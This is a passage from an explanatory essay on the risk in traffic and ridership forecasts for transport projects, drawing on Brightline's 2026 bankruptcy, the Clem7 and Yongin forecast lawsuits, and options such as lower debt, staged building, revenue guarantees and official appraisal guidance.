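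Additional borrowing by the railway's parent company left even less room for error. KBRA (2024) also rated $1.25 billion of notes that the parent planned to issue. For the same trains and ridership forecast, the average coverage ratio was 3.8 for the railway's own bonds but only 1.41 when KBRA counted the debt of both companies. Part of the difference may come from timing, since the notes were due in 2030 and the average would cover mostly years when ridership was still growing.

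### Who bore the loss

Brightline deferred interest payments in early 2026. On 24 September, 17 related companies filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a business keep running while it renegotiates its debts. The company that operates the trains did not file. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that creditors agreed to provide $490 million in new funding and that Brightline aimed to cut its debt from $5.5 billion to about $2.7 billion.

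How the losses will be divided is less clear. The headline *Brightline files bankruptcy with restructuring plan that leaves muni principal untouched* (Devitt, 2026) suggests that holders of municipal bonds, which a public agency issued on the railway's behalf, will eventually get back the full amount they lent. But Smart Cities Dive puts Brightline's municipal debt at $4.4 billion, well above the $2.7 billion target, so both reports can be right only if the headline refers to just some of those bonds.

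Neither Florida nor its counties were obliged to repay the 2024 bonds. Taxpayers still contributed, because the interest is exempt from federal income tax. The analyst quoted by Funk and Chapman expects future intercity railways to rely more on public money, which would leave taxpayers with more of the risk that private lenders bore here.

### Suing over a forecast

Investors can try to recover their losses from the forecaster. The Clem7, a toll tunnel in Brisbane, opened in 2010. Its owner, RiverCity Motorway, had raised money from the public using a forecast that traffic would start at about 60,000 vehicles a day and reach around 100,000 after 18 months. Once tolls began, traffic was below 30,000 vehicles a day. The company went into receivership in 2011 with about A$1.3 billion of debt.

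Investors and the receivers sued the engineering company AECOM, whose Australian subsidiary had prepared the traffic forecast. AECOM settled the claims in 2015 for about A$280 million, so no court decided whether the forecast had been negligent or misleading.

Under Australian law on share offers, a forecast is misleading if whoever made it lacked reasonable grounds for it, not merely because it proved wrong. The record of earlier projects could help a court decide what was reasonable. Investors could argue that a forecaster who knew the record should have disclosed it, while the forecaster could reply that large errors are normal and that sophisticated investors knew this too.

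The state-funded Korea Transport Institute forecast that more than 130,000 passengers a day would use the light railway in Yongin, South Korea, but fewer than 10,000 a day did in its first year, 2013. The city had signed a contract that protected the private operator's revenue, so taxpayers bore the cost of the shortfall. Residents sued to make the city claim damages from those responsible.

In July 2025, after almost 12 years of litigation, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that a former mayor and the institute were liable for about 21 billion won, including about 4 billion from the institute. It sent the question of the individual researchers' liability back to a lower court. The damages were about 5 percent of what the city had already paid the operator, so taxpayers still bore nearly all of the cost.

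Liability gives forecasters a reason to be careful, but it may also lead them to add disclaimers instead of improving their intervals. The Brightline bond document, for example, tells investors to rely on their own examination of the project. A forecaster who publishes a wide interval based on past errors has a better defence than one who publishes a single number, but may lose future work from a client who wants the project approved.

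### Borrowing less

A project with less debt can survive a larger shortfall. The next table shows the invented railway, with revenue of 100 and operating costs of 40, at different annual debt payments.

| Annual debt payment | Fall in revenue it can absorb | Risk with the benchmark's spread | Risk with the benchmark's spread and average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 27% | 74% |
| 20 | 40% | 11% | 51% |
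| 10 | 50% | 6.5% | 39% |
| None | 60% | 3.5% | 28% |

If the forecast is wrong only about the spread, halving the debt reduces the risk of default from 27 to 11 percent. If the forecast is also biased, the risk is still 51 percent with half the debt. The last row shows the chance that revenue won't cover operating costs. Lower debt can't help a railway in that position, and Brightline may have been in that position, given its operating losses.

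A project that borrows less also has to raise more money elsewhere. Shareholders can absorb a shortfall without a default, but they expect higher returns for taking that risk, and some projects will no longer attract enough money. Losing a project this way is useful if it looked affordable only because everyone underestimated the risk.

### Building in stages

Opening part of a line first lets investors see how accurate the forecasts are before they pay for the rest. Brightline's southern line carried about half the passengers forecast for 2019. Applying the same shortfall to the 6.5 million passengers projected for the longer line gives about 3.3 million, close to what Brightline carried in 2025 and 2026. The match could be luck, since commuters in Miami and tourists travelling to Orlando have different reasons to take a train.

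The warning had little effect on the company's plans. The 2019 result was known by the time Brightline resold $950 million of bonds in December 2020. The annual report the following April estimated that new stations and a commuter service would add 3 million passengers a year, an increase of about 45 percent. The pandemic had closed the railway by then, making it harder to tell how much ridership would have grown.

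Staging works best if investors agree in advance what result would stop the next stage. Otherwise sponsors can argue that the first stage did badly because the second was missing. They may be right, because a rail line becomes more useful as it reaches more places. Some projects can't be staged at all. A tunnel, for example, carries no traffic until it is finished.

### Guarantees that move the risk

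A government can protect lenders by promising to pay the difference whenever revenue falls below an agreed level. For the invented railway, a guarantee of 80 would ensure that it could always pay its operating costs and debts. The guarantee transfers the risk to taxpayers, who pay for each shortfall.

The guarantee's apparent cost depends on which distribution the government uses. With the sponsors' standard deviation, the expected payment is 0.04 a year, so the guarantee looks almost free. The expected payment rises to 5.5 with the benchmark's spread, and to 26, about a quarter of the forecast revenue, if the government also uses the benchmark's average.

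Governments sometimes ask for a share of high revenue in return. Suppose the government receives all revenue above 120. If the forecast is unbiased, this looks fair, because the government expects to pay 5.5 and receive 5.5. If average revenue is really 59, it can expect to pay 26 and receive 0.4.

Guarantees also give lenders less reason to check the forecast, when sponsors already have an incentive to inflate it. A government could limit this effect by covering only part of each shortfall, capping total payments, or basing the guaranteed level on the reference class instead of the sponsor's forecast. Each option leaves lenders with some of the risk, so they will charge more.

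### Track records, review and official guidance

If forecasters had to publish every forecast beside its outcome, clients could compare their records before hiring one. The A-Train's forecaster, which listed 20 earlier forecasts as credentials, would have had to show how they turned out. But outcomes take years to arrive, and few forecasters have worked on enough completed railways for a reliable comparison. A firm that accepts difficult projects would also look worse than one that forecasts traffic on existing roads. Published records may therefore be most useful when someone pools them into a reference class.

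An independent reviewer can catch errors that a sponsor has no reason to look for, but the reviewer's own downside case may still be too mild, as KBRA's long-term forecast for Brightline was. Reviewers who start from the sponsor's number may also stay too close to it because of anchoring. A lender can reduce this risk by asking the reviewer to estimate demand from the reference class before seeing the sponsor's forecast. It also helps if the reviewer's fee doesn't depend on whether the deal goes ahead.

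British appraisal guidance requires planners to consider more than one future. The Department for Transport provides high and low growth scenarios, as well as a set of standard national scenarios with different assumptions about things such as the economy, technology and travel behaviour. The national scenarios can show whether a road or railway would still be worth building if, for example, people travelled less. They don't come with probabilities, so a lender can't use them to calculate the risk of default. They also vary conditions outside the project, while many past errors came from misjudging how many people would choose the new line.

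US federal transit rules rely more on simplifying the forecast. Since 2013, the Federal Transit Administration has rated projects for its main grant programme on the ridership they would attract if they were open today, though sponsors can choose to add a forecast for a later year. Rating projects on current conditions removes much of the uncertainty about future population and jobs, but not the uncertainty about how many of today's travellers would switch to the new line. The agency also offers sponsors a standard model based on ridership on existing lines, which leaves them fewer assumptions to adjust.

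Neither system requires a sponsor to state the chance of a large shortfall and compare it with the record of similar projects. A funding agency could add this requirement with little effort, because the calculation needs only a reference class and a threshold. It is harder to collect the reference class, including projects whose owners would prefer to keep their figures private.

### When demand is higher than forecast

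A planner who corrects every forecast downwards may build too little. In the 2005 sample, traffic was more than 20 percent above forecast on 28 percent of roads. Travellers lose time to overcrowding, and operators lose revenue from the passengers they turn away. Brightline lost short-distance revenue this way because its popular trains had too few seats, even though the railway had far too few passengers overall to pay its debts.

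The best protection against both errors is to design the project so that the owner can add capacity later. Suppose extra capacity costs 10 to build now and 15 to add after opening. If there is a 10 percent chance of needing it, waiting costs 1.5 on average. Building now is cheaper only if the chance is above two-thirds, ignoring the cost of crowding in the meantime.

That cost can be substantial because expansion takes time. Brightline started with four-car trains of 240 seats and planned to lengthen them to seven cars and 450 seats. The new cars arrived from about one to two years after the Orlando extension opened. Trains are among the easier things to add, whereas a tunnel that is too narrow may need a second tunnel beside it. For such projects, the upper end of the forecast interval matters as much to engineers as the lower end does to lenders.
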